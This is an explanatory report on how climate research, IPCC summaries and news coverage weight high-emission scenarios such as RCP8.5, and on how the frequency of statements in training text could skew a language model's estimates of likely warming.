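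Jehn and colleagues used two concentrations. They expected 550 parts per million if governments carried out their stated policies. They chose 700 because many scenarios exceed it by 2100, including six of the nine SSP scenarios that were either baselines or 6.0 pathways. At 700 parts per million, they found the following:

- The most likely warming was 3 °C, which received less than 3% of mentions.
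- Warming of 3 °C or more had a probability of about two-thirds and received just over 10% of mentions.
- Warming of 6 °C or more had a probability of 10% and received less than 1% of mentions.

More than half of all mentions were of 1.5 °C. One of the six reports was specifically about that level of warming, but 1.5 °C was still overrepresented when Jehn and colleagues removed that report.

A text search for "8 °C" also finds mentions that aren't about global temperature change. The 2014 report on impacts mentions 8 °C three times, once for local warming in the Arctic and once for the temperature that suits salmon. Jehn and colleagues therefore checked the mentions between 5 and 10 °C by hand. The share about a change in global temperature ranged from none at 10 °C to 57% at 7 °C, and most of the mentions in that share were about the last ice age or climate sensitivity.

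In the follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn and co-authors (2022) extended the count to about 11,000 mentions in IPCC reports up to April 2022. The first four assessments gave roughly equal space to warming above and below 2 °C. In the sixth, only 14% of mentions were of temperatures above 2 °C, and 49% were of 1.5 °C alone. They also checked 60 random mentions of each temperature and found that 70–90% concerned global warming for temperatures up to 4 °C, but only 10–40% did for higher temperatures. Correcting for these false matches would therefore make high warming's share of mentions even smaller.

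The check does not address a larger problem, which is that a genuine mention of global temperature may describe what governments want rather than what anyone expects. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, for example, governments aim to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. Jehn and colleagues themselves call policymakers' demand for research on these targets the most obvious explanation for their result. They also suggest that scientists, after years of being accused of alarmism, may prefer less dramatic findings.

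### How both counts can be right

The two counts cover different kinds of sentences. "Under RCP8.5, maize yields fall by a fifth" adds only to Pielke's count, while "Governments agreed to pursue 1.5 °C" adds only to Jehn's. A chapter on impacts can contain many sentences of both kinds.

The measured share of extreme scenarios depends heavily on whether mentions are counted by scenario name or by temperature. In a guide to the scenarios, Klepac and colleagues match SSP5-8.5 with warming above 4 °C, SSP3-7.0 with warming below 4 °C and SSP2-4.5 with warming below 3 °C. The IPCC's central estimate for SSP3-7.0 is 3.6 °C. By these figures, 51% of the SSP mentions in the 2021 search concern a world at least 3 °C warmer. Temperatures in that range made up just over 10% of temperature mentions in the IPCC reports that Jehn and colleagues analysed.

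The trends between the fifth and sixth assessments also differ. The most extreme scenarios' share of mentions rose in the physical science reports, while the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports as a whole shifted downwards. The choice of texts explains part of the difference, since Pielke's search also covers individual papers. But Jehn and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one in the IPCC reports when they searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for temperatures alongside "climate change". Their searches returned too many false matches for exact figures, but the result suggests that whether a study counts scenarios or temperatures matters more than which texts it searches.

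Neither count records how carefully a sentence states its conditions. Warin and Bisson (2026), in *AI-assisted longitudinal comparison of scenario knowledge representation in IPCC synthesis reports*, examined this in a study for the journal *PLOS Climate*. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages most relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. They put the same questions to all six synthesis reports since 1990, on four subjects:

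- how cutting emissions and adapting to warming lead to different futures
- new technologies and the limits on expanding them
- combined social and economic risks and the strain on governments
- the removal of carbon dioxide from the air

Early reports often discuss conditions only in words, while later ones increasingly use numbers, defined probability terms and stories about society. Carbon removal, for example, is almost absent from the first reports, appears in the fifth as an assumption inside models, and is treated in the sixth as a necessary but limited part of reaching net-zero emissions. The basic logic hardly changed, since every report treats delayed emissions cuts as a cause of greater future risk.

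Warin and Bisson did not measure how much space each scenario gets, so their study does not show whether the reports are skewed. It does suggest that recent reports do more to help readers tell a conditional statement from a forecast. The language model they used may have introduced errors, because a model trained on recent climate writing might attribute later ideas to a report from 1990. Bisson said in SKEMA's *Research* (2026), an article from his business school, that they used AI to organise sources and ask consistent questions, not to supply climate expertise.

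Jehn and co-authors found that synthesis reports usually have the most balanced mix of temperatures of any IPCC reports, so good practice in them may not extend to the thousands of papers they are based on.

### Skewed compared with what?

One simple measure of skew is a scenario's share of mentions divided by its likelihood under a reference distribution. The text overrepresents the scenario if the ratio is above 1 and underrepresents it if the ratio is below 1.

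The world will not follow any pathway exactly, so a pathway also needs a range of futures around it before it can have a likelihood. One way to set these ranges is to assign each possible level of heating to the nearest RCP, which puts the boundary between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5 at 7.25 watts per square metre. In the Resources for the Future projections that Kopp cites, 95% of outcomes are below 7.1 watts per square metre, so RCP8.5 has a likelihood of less than 5%. The two middle pathways, RCP4.5 and RCP6.0, have a combined likelihood of nearly 90%, but they accounted for only 40% of RCP mentions in 2021.

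The table shows the measure for both kinds of count. The 8% and 40% figures are approximate and are based on the assumption that the published ranges follow a bell curve.

| What was counted | Share of mentions | Reference distribution | Likelihood | Share ÷ likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 in the 2021 search | 39% | Equal weight for each RCP | 25% | 1.6 |
| RCP8.5 in the 2021 search | 39% | Resources for the Future | under 5% | about 8 or more |
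| RCP2.6 in the 2021 search | 21% | Resources for the Future | about 8% | about 2.6 |
| 3 °C or more in IPCC reports | just over 10% | Wagner and Weitzman, 700 ppm | about 67% | about 0.15 |
| 3 °C or more in IPCC reports | just over 10% | Rhodium | about 40% | about 0.25 |
| 3 °C or more in IPCC reports | just over 10% | Pielke's plausible scenarios | 0% | no upper limit |

RCP8.5 is overrepresented relative to both references. RCP2.6 is also overrepresented relative to the projections, which fits the habit of contrasting a high scenario with a low one. The result for temperatures depends much more on the reference, ranging from severe underrepresentation to overrepresentation.

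The references at either end of that range have weaknesses. Wagner and Weitzman's probabilities are for eventual warming, after the oceans have had centuries to adjust, whereas most disputes about scenarios concern 2100. Jehn and colleagues justify their choice of 700 parts per million, which assumes fairly high emissions, partly by pointing to baseline scenarios. When they left out the special report on 1.5 °C, mentions and probabilities roughly matched at 550 parts per million, the level they associated with stated policies. Much of the neglect they found therefore depends on one special report and on the assumption that emissions will be higher than stated policies imply.

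Pielke's distribution has the opposite problem. It uses a single central estimate of warming for each scenario and so leaves out uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds. So does an earlier version by Pielke, Matthew Burgess and Ritchie, in which 71% of the most plausible scenarios gave between 2 and 3 °C of warming by 2100, with a median of 2.2 °C, as the magazine Reason reported. The emissions that *Climate change scenarios in fisheries and aquatic conservation research* considers most plausible would cause about 2 to 3 °C with a middling climate response, but 1.5 to 4 °C when other responses are included. The zero in the table means that none of Pielke's plausible scenarios has a central estimate above 3 °C, not that warming of 3 °C or more is impossible.

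Rhodium's projection is the best of the three for this purpose because it covers uncertainty about both emissions and the climate. Compared with that projection, IPCC reports do underrepresent warming of 3 °C or more, though by less than Jehn and colleagues found. This comparison still counts every mention of the 1.5 °C target as if it were a prediction.

Jehn and colleagues argue that research should reflect risk, which depends on harm as well as probability, since the damage from high warming is likely to be disproportionately severe. As an invented example, suppose that 4 °C of warming has a 5% chance and would do ten times as much harm as 2.5 °C, which has a 50% chance. The expected harm is then the same, and a research funder could reasonably pay for equal numbers of studies on each. Anyone who judged likelihood by the number of studies would conclude that the two outcomes were equally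 probable, although 2.5 °C is ten times as likely. A literature that is well balanced by risk can therefore still mislead a language model that treats frequency as likelihood.

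## Do summaries, newspapers and campaigns lean towards severe outcomes?

The IPCC's summaries are somewhat more severe than the technical text they condense, and news reports are somewhat more severe than the summaries. The main measurement comes from *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. It found that writers mostly make a claim more severe by stressing the high end of a range, and hardly ever by picking the worst-case scenario. Campaign text includes striking examples of leaning both towards and away from severe outcomes, but nobody appears to have measured it in the same way.

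### Three ways to make a claim more severe

Galiani and colleagues matched about 114,000 pairs of claims, covering all six IPCC assessments from 1990 to 2023. Some pairs compare a Technical Summary with its Summary for Policymakers. Others compare the Summary for Policymakers with coverage in ten major US and UK outlets. The coverage came from 116,000 articles, and three language models scored the pairs: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*

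The models looked for three kinds of change. The examples in the table are invented, using figures from the IPCC's 2021 report.

| Measure | What it captures | Source | More severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity shift | Stress on the high end of a range | Seas rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres under SSP5-8.5 | Seas rise by as much as a metre under SSP5-8.5 |
| Uncertainty compression | Loss of the IPCC's probability terms | Seas are likely to rise by 0.44 to 0.76 metres under SSP2-4.5 | Seas will rise by 0.44 to 0.76 metres under SSP2-4.5 |
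| Scenario salience | Selective use of some scenarios | Warming estimates for all five scenarios, from 1.4 to 4.4 °C | Only the 4.4 °C estimate for SSP5-8.5 |

Severity shift had the largest effect. The models scored it from −2 to +2, and the averages are given as a percentage of the maximum. Between the Technical Summary and the Summary for Policymakers, the average was +4% to +13%, depending on the assessment, and was highest in 2007. News coverage added another 5% to 9%.

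A score of +13% means that claims moved up by an average of 0.26 points on a scale that goes up to 2, as would happen if about a quarter of them moved up by one point and the rest did not move. It does not mean that the summary overstated sea-level rise by 13%. The summaries and articles also stayed within the ranges that the IPCC accepts, but a true statement, such as that seas could rise by a metre, can still leave out the lower figure.

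The three most recent Summaries for Policymakers shifted further than the first three, and news coverage has been more severe than the summaries since the third assessment, in 2001. Among the outlets, The Guardian amplified claims most, The Wall Street Journal toned them down most, and Fox News stayed closest to its source. The overall result held when either newspaper was removed. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had diverged over three earlier assessments but were almost identical in the sixth. A text collection with a balanced mix of newspapers could therefore still lean towards severity.

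Uncertainty compression had a smaller but consistent effect, and scenario salience had almost none. RCP8.5 was already prominent in the research papers, and its share of the text would have grown at every step if summary writers and then journalists had each favoured it further. Galiani and colleagues found little sign of that. Their result suggests that the later steps mainly add a different distortion, which would remain even if every writer gave each scenario its proper weight.

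### Is scenario choice hidden inside the ranges?

Pielke accepts the overall finding but disputes how Galiani and colleagues divide it among the three measures. He argues that severity shift already includes the largest effect of scenario choice. Many IPCC ranges span several scenarios. In the range of 1.4 to 4.4 °C of warming, for example, the top figure is the central estimate for SSP5-8.5. A journalist who writes "up to 4.4 °C" has in effect chosen the highest scenario, but a scorer may record this as stressing the top of a range.

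Reports of sea-level rise can combine a higher scenario with a figure from the top of that scenario's range. The 2021 range for SSP2-4.5 has a midpoint of 0.60 metres, while the range for SSP5-8.5 has a midpoint of 0.82 metres and a top of 1.01. If an article gives only "up to a metre", its figure is about 0.41 metres above the SSP2-4.5 midpoint. The switch to a higher scenario accounts for 0.22 metres of this difference, and the move up within that scenario's range accounts for 0.19. If the article names no scenario, a scorer could easily count the whole difference as severity shift.

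Journalists almost never name the scenario. *Communicating climate futures* (Painter, Marshall and Leitzell, 2024) examined 252 articles from Britain, the United States, India, Africa and the Reuters news agency, all published within about three days of the IPCC's three main reports of 2021 and 2022. Only seven mentioned the SSPs, and 18 explained, even briefly, how scientists calculate the scenarios. A measure that relied on scenario labels would find very little in such coverage. Scorers have other clues, since nearly half of the articles on the physical science report used the word "scenario", sometimes in phrases such as "worst-case scenario".

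Pielke's objection is weaker for the IPCC's own summaries. The 2021 Summary for Policymakers on physical science mentions SSPs 175 times, so a preference for the highest one should have been easy to detect. RCP8.5 also cannot explain the 2007 peak, because it did not appear until 2011. However, an older scenario could have had the same effect, since the highest one published in 2000 projected about as much warming.

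Pielke has found a real blind spot in the measure, but he does not estimate its size, and the data files were not yet available when he wrote. Researchers could estimate it by rescoring only the claims whose range belongs to a single named scenario. If most of the severity shift remained, Pielke would be wrong about its main cause. Until someone does this, "almost none" is best taken to mean that writers seldom single out the worst-case scenario openly, not that RCP8.5 and its successor had no influence on the figures they quote.

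He also calls the measured shift a minimum, because Galiani and colleagues examined only two transitions in his seven-stage chain. That follows only if none of the other stages leans the opposite way. Jehn and colleagues give one reason to doubt this, because their temperature counts showed that IPCC reports gave little space to high warming.

### Can language models judge severity fairly?

The scorers may share the lean they were supposed to measure. Tamang (2025), for example, reports that GPT models often overestimate climate impacts compared with the IPCC. If the models learned this from news coverage and summaries, Galiani and colleagues were measuring the lean of such text with models partly shaped by it.

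Some of the error would cancel out, because each score compares two texts. A model that overrated the severity of all climate claims would do so for both the source and the summary. But a model might also rate plain, vivid wording as more severe. Technical Summaries are full of numbers and qualifications, while newspapers use short sentences and strong verbs, so that model's scores would show a shift even if the content were identical. Even a small error could account for the smallest result for the IPCC's summaries, +4%, which is only 0.08 points.

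Scores from all three models showed a shift in the same direction, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's model. The models could plausibly share an error, though, because developers train them on much of the same public text. Gemini's scores were lower than the others', which shows that the size of the shift depends on the model used as judge. The direction is therefore better established than the percentages.

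The ranking of outlets is more trustworthy than the overall level of their scores, although the models might have reacted to each newspaper's style. A constant upward error would raise every outlet's score equally, so it could not explain why The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal are at opposite ends.

Comparing the models with human judges would be a stronger check than comparing them with each other. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that researchers who measure text with language models need a small validation sample, because they cannot assess the errors without one and the choice of model or prompt can greatly change the results. Human judges can be unreliable too. Painter and colleagues used only six articles to test whether their two readers agreed, and on some questions agreement was no better than chance.

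*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a check for cases without a reliable human benchmark: ask a model to reconstruct a passage from its labels, then see whether the meaning is preserved. This should expose vague or arbitrary labels. It might miss a consistent bias, because a model that overrates severity when labelling a passage could make the opposite error when reconstructing it.

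Two simple controls would address the problem more directly. Researchers could rewrite technical claims in newspaper style without changing their content and check whether the models score the new versions as more severe. They could also swap the two texts in each pair, which should reverse the sign of the score without changing its size, unless the judge is biased towards scoring every summary as exaggerated.

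### The case that scientists understate

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists lean away from severe outcomes, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". They proposed that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

Much of their evidence comes from comparing old projections with what happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. They also cite a 2008 comparison by Pielke himself, who found that sea level had risen faster than two of three earlier IPCC reports had forecast. For temperature, he found that the first report's forecast was too high and the later ones were about right.

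Their most detailed case is the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. Satellites and field measurements had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC did not trust the models to project this process, so it left future changes in ice flow out of its published range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 and noted the omission. Soon afterwards, individual scientists estimated rises of up to 2 metres. The IPCC's 2021 range for its highest scenario starts at 0.63 metres, above the top of the 2007 range, though the two use slightly different baselines.

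Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists about the pressure to be cautious. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that scientists' best guesses about climate change were often worse than the figures in IPCC reports.

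This evidence covers a small number of cases, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge, and part of it now looks weaker. They counted the fast growth of emissions in the 2000s, which matched the highest scenarios of the time, as another sign of underestimation, but that growth later flattened. The sea-level evidence has held up much better.

Pielke says that the new results "directly contradict" the least-drama thesis, but the two studies make different comparisons. Brysse and colleagues mostly compare the IPCC's projections with observations, whereas Galiani and colleagues compare the IPCC's summaries with its own technical text. The 2007 assessment fits both accounts. It had the largest severity shift of the six, but even the top of its sea-level range was only 0.59 metres.

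A commentary from the London School of Economics (LSE) argues that the Summary for Policymakers is if anything conservative, because governments, including those of major fossil fuel producers, vet every word. It reports that some governments had statements in the final draft removed or altered. The approved summary could still show a shift towards severity if the scientists' draft was even more severe. Comparing the drafts with the approved texts, rather than comparing only finished documents, would show whether the authors or the governments cause the shift.

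### Which papers reach the news

Newspapers also report on individual studies, and their choice of studies can skew press text. *The climate change research that makes the front page* (Perga, Sarrasin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51,230 climate change papers published in 2020. Only about 9% received any news coverage, and about 2% received more than 20 mentions.

They then compared the 100 most covered papers with a random sample. Of the natural science papers in the top 100, 56% reported the rate or size of changes across a continent or the world, compared with 4% in the random sample. About 40% of those were projections to the end of the century. Research on energy, technology, economics and local solutions received much less attention than its share of the literature would suggest. The researchers write in Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, that the ten most covered studies included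 work on megadrought, on hurricanes that last longer in a warmer world and on whether polar bears will survive to 2100.

Perga and colleagues did not score severity or count scenarios, but their result still matters for scenario skew because the choice of scenario makes the most difference in global projections for 2100. Pielke looked through their data and found that RCP8.5 featured in four of the five most covered papers. Five papers are too few to show that journalists favour it. If 60% of all projection studies used RCP8.5, for example, at least four of any five picked at random would use it about a third of the time. To test whether journalists favour it, someone would have to compare many more covered papers with uncovered ones on the same subjects.

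Galiani and colleagues would not have detected this kind of selection, because they compared news coverage with the IPCC's summaries, not with the research literature. Newspapers could therefore treat the scenarios fairly when the IPCC publishes a report and still give RCP8.5 too much space when they cover new studies between reports.

The pattern may also change from year to year. Carbon Brief ranks climate papers by their attention in news and social media, and its top paper of 2025 was an annual update on current temperatures, emissions and sea level. Such an update depends much less on the choice of scenario than a projection for 2100 does.

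Pielke, Ursula Rick and Max Boykoff evaluated 20 years of reporting on sea-level rise and found it highly consistent with the scientific literature and the IPCC. Their result is compatible with a shift towards severe outcomes within the accepted ranges, because a newspaper can report every number correctly and still favour the larger ones.

Journalists sometimes turn a conditional statement into a forecast. Painter and colleagues found the words "prediction" or "forecast", or forms of them, in 24% of articles about the physical science report, 18% of those about the report on impacts, and only 2% of those about the report on cutting emissions. They point out that the emissions report's Summary for Policymakers, unlike the other two, warned readers that the projections were neither predictions nor forecasts. The difference in subject could also explain the lower share, but a one-line warning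 would take little effort to include.

### Campaigns in both directions

One of the best-known distortions of an IPCC report began in the news, and activists then took it up. In 2018 the IPCC found that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require global emissions to fall by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. According to Painter and colleagues, numerous articles presented 2030 as a deadline for action, which became "12 years" left to avoid disaster. Some politicians and groups such as Extinction Rebellion then used the deadline to demand radical action. The original statement described what it would take to meet a target. The slogan made the target sound like a cliff edge, and some of the IPCC's own authors objected. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, a 2019 article, called the deadline "entirely wrong". (Wagner is the economist whose probabilities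 Jehn and colleagues used, and hardly someone who dismisses climate risk.)

By 2021, talk of a hard deadline before catastrophe had largely disappeared from news reports on the IPCC. Painter and colleagues found it in fewer than 10% of the articles they studied, and in only 6% after excluding articles that rejected the idea. Earlier studies of news coverage of the 2007 and 2013–14 IPCC reports had found much more language of fear and disaster. Painter and colleagues did not examine campaign material, so their results don't show whether campaigners also dropped such language.

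On the other side, opponents of climate policy exaggerated what the retirement of SSP5-8.5 in 2026 meant. The scientists had called very high emissions "implausible", but on 17 May the author Michael Shellenberger told Fox News viewers that the most catastrophic scenario was "impossible". Two days later the Fox host Greg Gutfeld claimed that the United Nations had "rescinded all dire predictions" about the climate. Shellenberger removed the uncertainty from a judgement, much as uncertainty compression does, and Gutfeld extended a decision about one emissions path to every projection.

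These examples come from Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, a list compiled by a progressive group that monitors conservative media. It shows that such claims reached large audiences but not how common they were, because the group searched specifically for them. Its title also wrongly attributes the revision to the IPCC, one of the mistakes President Trump made. In a more careful piece on the list, the editors of National Review used the news to attack "climate alarmism" but conceded that the explanation for the scenario's retirement could also be read as justifying current climate policy.

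Public, another outlet critical of the IPCC, claimed that asset managers had put trillions of dollars into funds on the assumption that the high-end scenario was the likely future, and that this assumption had "now collapsed". Critics complained that such coverage turned good news into bad. *News Corp Misrepresents Good Climate News As Bad* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, highlights an analysis that made this point about Rupert Murdoch's newspapers.

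The IPCC did little to correct the record on the paper. Its press office said the IPCC does not comment on individual publications and would assess this one in its next round of reports. The office also repeated that every increment of warming intensifies hazards.

The measurement by Galiani and colleagues also soon became campaign material. PJ Media (2026), a conservative website, wrote that Pielke now "has the receipts to prove" that the IPCC exaggerates, although Pielke had called the findings preliminary. The Spectator Australia described the working paper as "peer-reviewed". Both writers were discussing exaggeration by others, but they made this result sound more certain than it was.

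For campaign text as a whole, the evidence is thin. Merry and Mattingly (2024), in *Framing the climate crisis*, used software to analyse news stories and environmental groups' statements about IPCC reports from 2013 to 2022. They found only limited changes in tone and content, even though the reports described increasingly dire consequences. This is some evidence that the coverage and statements did not become steadily more fatalistic. But a stable tone could be consistently accurate or consistently exaggerated, and finding out which would require comparing the texts with the IPCC's own claims.

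No comparable measurement seems to exist for groups that play down climate risk, or for the coverage of May 2026. Painter and colleagues found no criticism of the scenarios by organised sceptics in their 252 articles from 2021 and 2022, which included coverage from Fox News and The Wall Street Journal. Repeating their count on the 2026 coverage would show how far the dismissive argument has spread in mainstream news. Measuring its effect on the balance of the text would also require estimating how much each side publishes, including copies, because a few widely copied articles could outweigh thousands that appear only once.

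## How could the balance of training text become a model's judgement?

Pretraining rewards a language model for matching how often statements occur in its text, regardless of how likely the events they describe are. The model could therefore rate a future as probable because writers discuss it constantly, unless other text or later training corrects for this. Researchers have mostly tested this mechanism on other subjects, such as medicine, retracted papers and invented facts, so applying their results to climate scenarios requires a further inference.

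### What the training objective rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the pretraining objective as

L(q) = E[−log q(x)]

Here x is a passage from the training text, q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, and E is the average over the whole text. Training adjusts the model to make L as small as possible.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the words "By 2100 the world will warm by" occur many times in a corpus, and "4.4 °C" follows in 40% of cases. If the model gives "4.4 °C" a probability of q, its average loss on whether that figure comes next is

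−0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.4/q = 0.6/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.4, the frequency in the text. The model's loss is then 0.67 (with natural logarithms). If the real chance of such warming were 3% and the model used that figure, its loss would be 1.42, so training would push its estimate from the correct 3% towards 40%.

The same calculation applies to every context, so a model that fitted its corpus perfectly would reproduce the corpus's conditional frequencies, meaning how often each continuation follows each opening.

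No real model fits that well. Most long openings occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, and Kalai and colleagues point out that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. But they show that a looser match, a form of calibration, follows from the training objective. If the total probability a model gives to all passages above some probability threshold differs from those passages' share of the text, scaling their probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so training can still improve the fit.

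A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the occasions when they give a 30% chance of rain. The model here is calibrated to its training text instead. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Most text agrees with the right answers to exam questions, so matching the text is nearly the same as matching the truth, but this does not hold on a subject with scenario skew.

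### A question that names no scenario

A question about warming "under SSP5-8.5" tells the model which part of its text applies. If the question names no scenario, the answer is a mixture:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, scenario) × w(scenario)

The weight w is the scenario's share of the relevant text. A forecaster would use the same formula but weight each scenario by its likelihood. If the two sets of weights differ, the model's answer will be inaccurate even if everything it has learned about each scenario is correct.

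*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of this kind to explain errors in general. In this account, a prompt can lead to an answer by several hidden paths, and a path that was common in pretraining can outweigh the one that the prompt requires. One example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models say to walk, even though the car has to get there too, presumably because so much text links short distances with walking.

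The mixture is an assumption about how models behave, which Hu and colleagues support by testing models' answers rather than counting training text. They expect it to fail where writers often discuss two alternatives together, because a model can learn from those passages when each one applies. Plenty of climate text compares scenarios side by side, so the formula is best read as the result to expect if nothing else intervenes.

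In the table's worked example, the shares and likelihoods are made up, but the temperatures are the IPCC's central estimates for SSP5-8.5, SSP2-4.5 and SSP1-2.6.

| Scenario | Warming (°C) | Share of text | Likelihood | Warming × share | Warming × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 4.4 | 40% | 3% | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| Middle | 2.7 | 30% | 70% | 0.81 | 1.89 |
| Cool | 1.8 | 30% | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
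| Mean | – | – | – | about 3.1 | about 2.5 |

The text-weighted mean is about 0.6 °C too high, which is less than the difference between some published estimates. The estimated chance of the hot case is far less accurate, at 40% instead of 3%, and that error would matter much more to someone planning a sea wall.

A chatbot also has to give an answer, which may never include a mean, and this can turn a moderate skew in the text into a complete one in the output. If the model picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it would give 4.4 °C two times in five. If it always gave the most probable answer, it would give 4.4 °C every time. Under the likelihoods in the table, the most probable answer would be 2.7 °C.

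A count of papers is a poor proxy for w, because papers may not be the text most relevant to a typical question. RCP8.5 accounted for 39% of the RCP mentions in Pielke's 2021 search of Google Scholar, but people seldom ask chatbots questions in the style of a journal abstract. Encyclopedia entries, news explainers and FAQ pages are closer to the wording of a typical question, and the balance of scenarios in them may be quite different.

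### Repetition taken as evidence

If 50 websites copy a press release about one RCP8.5 study, they add 50 documents but no new evidence. A careful reader would discount the copies, but a model is trained to predict every copy that the developer's duplicate filter misses, so each of those copies raises w.

van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *On Fact and Frequency*, found a hint of this in climate claims. They collected false statements that three language models had correctly labelled false, and reworded them to express uncertainty, for instance with "may" or "it is believed". They then asked each model for a verdict on the new versions and, separately, for a score from 1 to 100 for how often people make such statements. Statements with higher scores were more likely to escape the label "false". For OpenAI's model, each extra point multiplied the odds of escaping by about 1.07, and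 the link was weaker in the other two models. The scores are the models' own guesses at frequency, and nobody checked them against training text. A statement that sounds reasonable might also get both a higher score and a kinder verdict.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested repetition against the quality of the source. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account. They had 13 openly available models choose between the two tables in each pair. The models' preferences were largely the same, with government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last.

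A single repetition reversed this ranking. When the prompt contained the social media table twice and the government table once, all 13 models favoured the social media version, even when both copies came from the same account. When Schuster and colleagues instead named two social media accounts as sources of a single table, the models still preferred the government version. The repeated text therefore mattered more than the number of sources behind it. Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases did not fully restore the original ranking.

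This experiment tested the effect of text in the prompt, not in the training data. Two identical tables a few lines apart are much easier to match than copies scattered through trillions of tokens, and the models had to choose without writing out any reasoning. The result makes it plausible that volume alone could also outweigh good sources in a training corpus, but only experiments that change the training text can show this. The next section covers those experiments.

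### Losing the "if"

A model trained on a paper reporting that the world warms by 4.4 °C under SSP5-8.5 learns something true. The paper names the scenario, so a model that fitted its training text perfectly would not apply the finding to questions that name no scenario. In principle, researchers could publish thousands of such papers without changing the model's answer to "How much will the world warm?"

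However, Painter and colleagues found that journalists almost never name the scenario. An article that gives "up to 4.4 °C by 2100" without naming a scenario gives the model an example of how to answer a question that doesn't name one either. Such articles could influence that answer more than a much larger number of papers that do name the scenario.

The table above can be extended with a hypothetical set of 100 texts, 40 about the hot scenario and 30 about each of the two others. Writers drop the label from 20 of the hot texts, because a large number makes a good headline, but from only five texts about each of the others. The hot scenario then accounts for two-thirds of the 30 unlabelled texts, compared with 40% of the whole set. The unlabelled texts, which most resemble the question, are therefore more skewed than the literature.

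Models can also lose a condition that the text states, because they generalise across similar sentences. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports such losses in medicine. When guidance had changed, common faults in the models' answers included omitting critical qualifiers, misstating the strength or certainty of a recommendation, and applying it to the wrong group of patients. A recommendation that holds only for certain patients resembles a projection that holds only for certain emissions, although the condition is usually easier to spot in medical advice than in a scenario code.

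The rewording experiment by van de Sande and colleagues also included conditional sentences. Across all types of rewording, about a quarter of the statements lost the label "false". With conditional wording, only about a fifth did, so adding an "if" usually left the verdict unchanged. That is often reasonable, since a condition does not make a false claim true, though the researchers took no position on the right verdict. Phrases such as "it is believed" had the largest effect, removing the label about half the time. A report that people believe something can be correct even when the belief is wrong.

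### Old text outnumbers corrections

The 2026 judgement that such high emissions are implausible came after the more than 45,000 studies that Pielke had counted by 2024. If papers repeating the judgement came out at 30 a day, the recent rate for papers on RCP8.5 and its successor, they would take about four years to match that total. A model that relied only on the amount of text would therefore be slow to reflect the correction.

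Training text also tends to be older than a model's stated cutoff date suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and checked which month's versions a model predicted best. They called that month the model's effective cutoff. The method works even when a developer keeps its training data private. The RedPajama models predicted the versions from mid-2019 best, even though their training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data predated 2023.

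Cheng and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and duplicate filters miss copies that differ in small ways, such as spacing or citation numbers. Models trained on another collection, the Pile, matched the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia it contained, because its builders had included that copy three times. When a later version removed the duplicates, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

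These were small models by current standards, and some newer ones seem to have a clearer cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of how well models answer questions about dated events, found that xAI's Grok-4 did well on events from 2021 to late 2024 and much worse on later ones. But a new event adds to the record rather than revising it, so knowing about the event does not show which version of a revised fact a model gives more weight.

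Retracted papers are a closer parallel, because the original stays in circulation while the correction is short and easy to miss. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small version of ChatGPT, the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. They asked it to rate each paper's quality 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. In a follow-up, they asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and it responded positively about two-thirds of the time.

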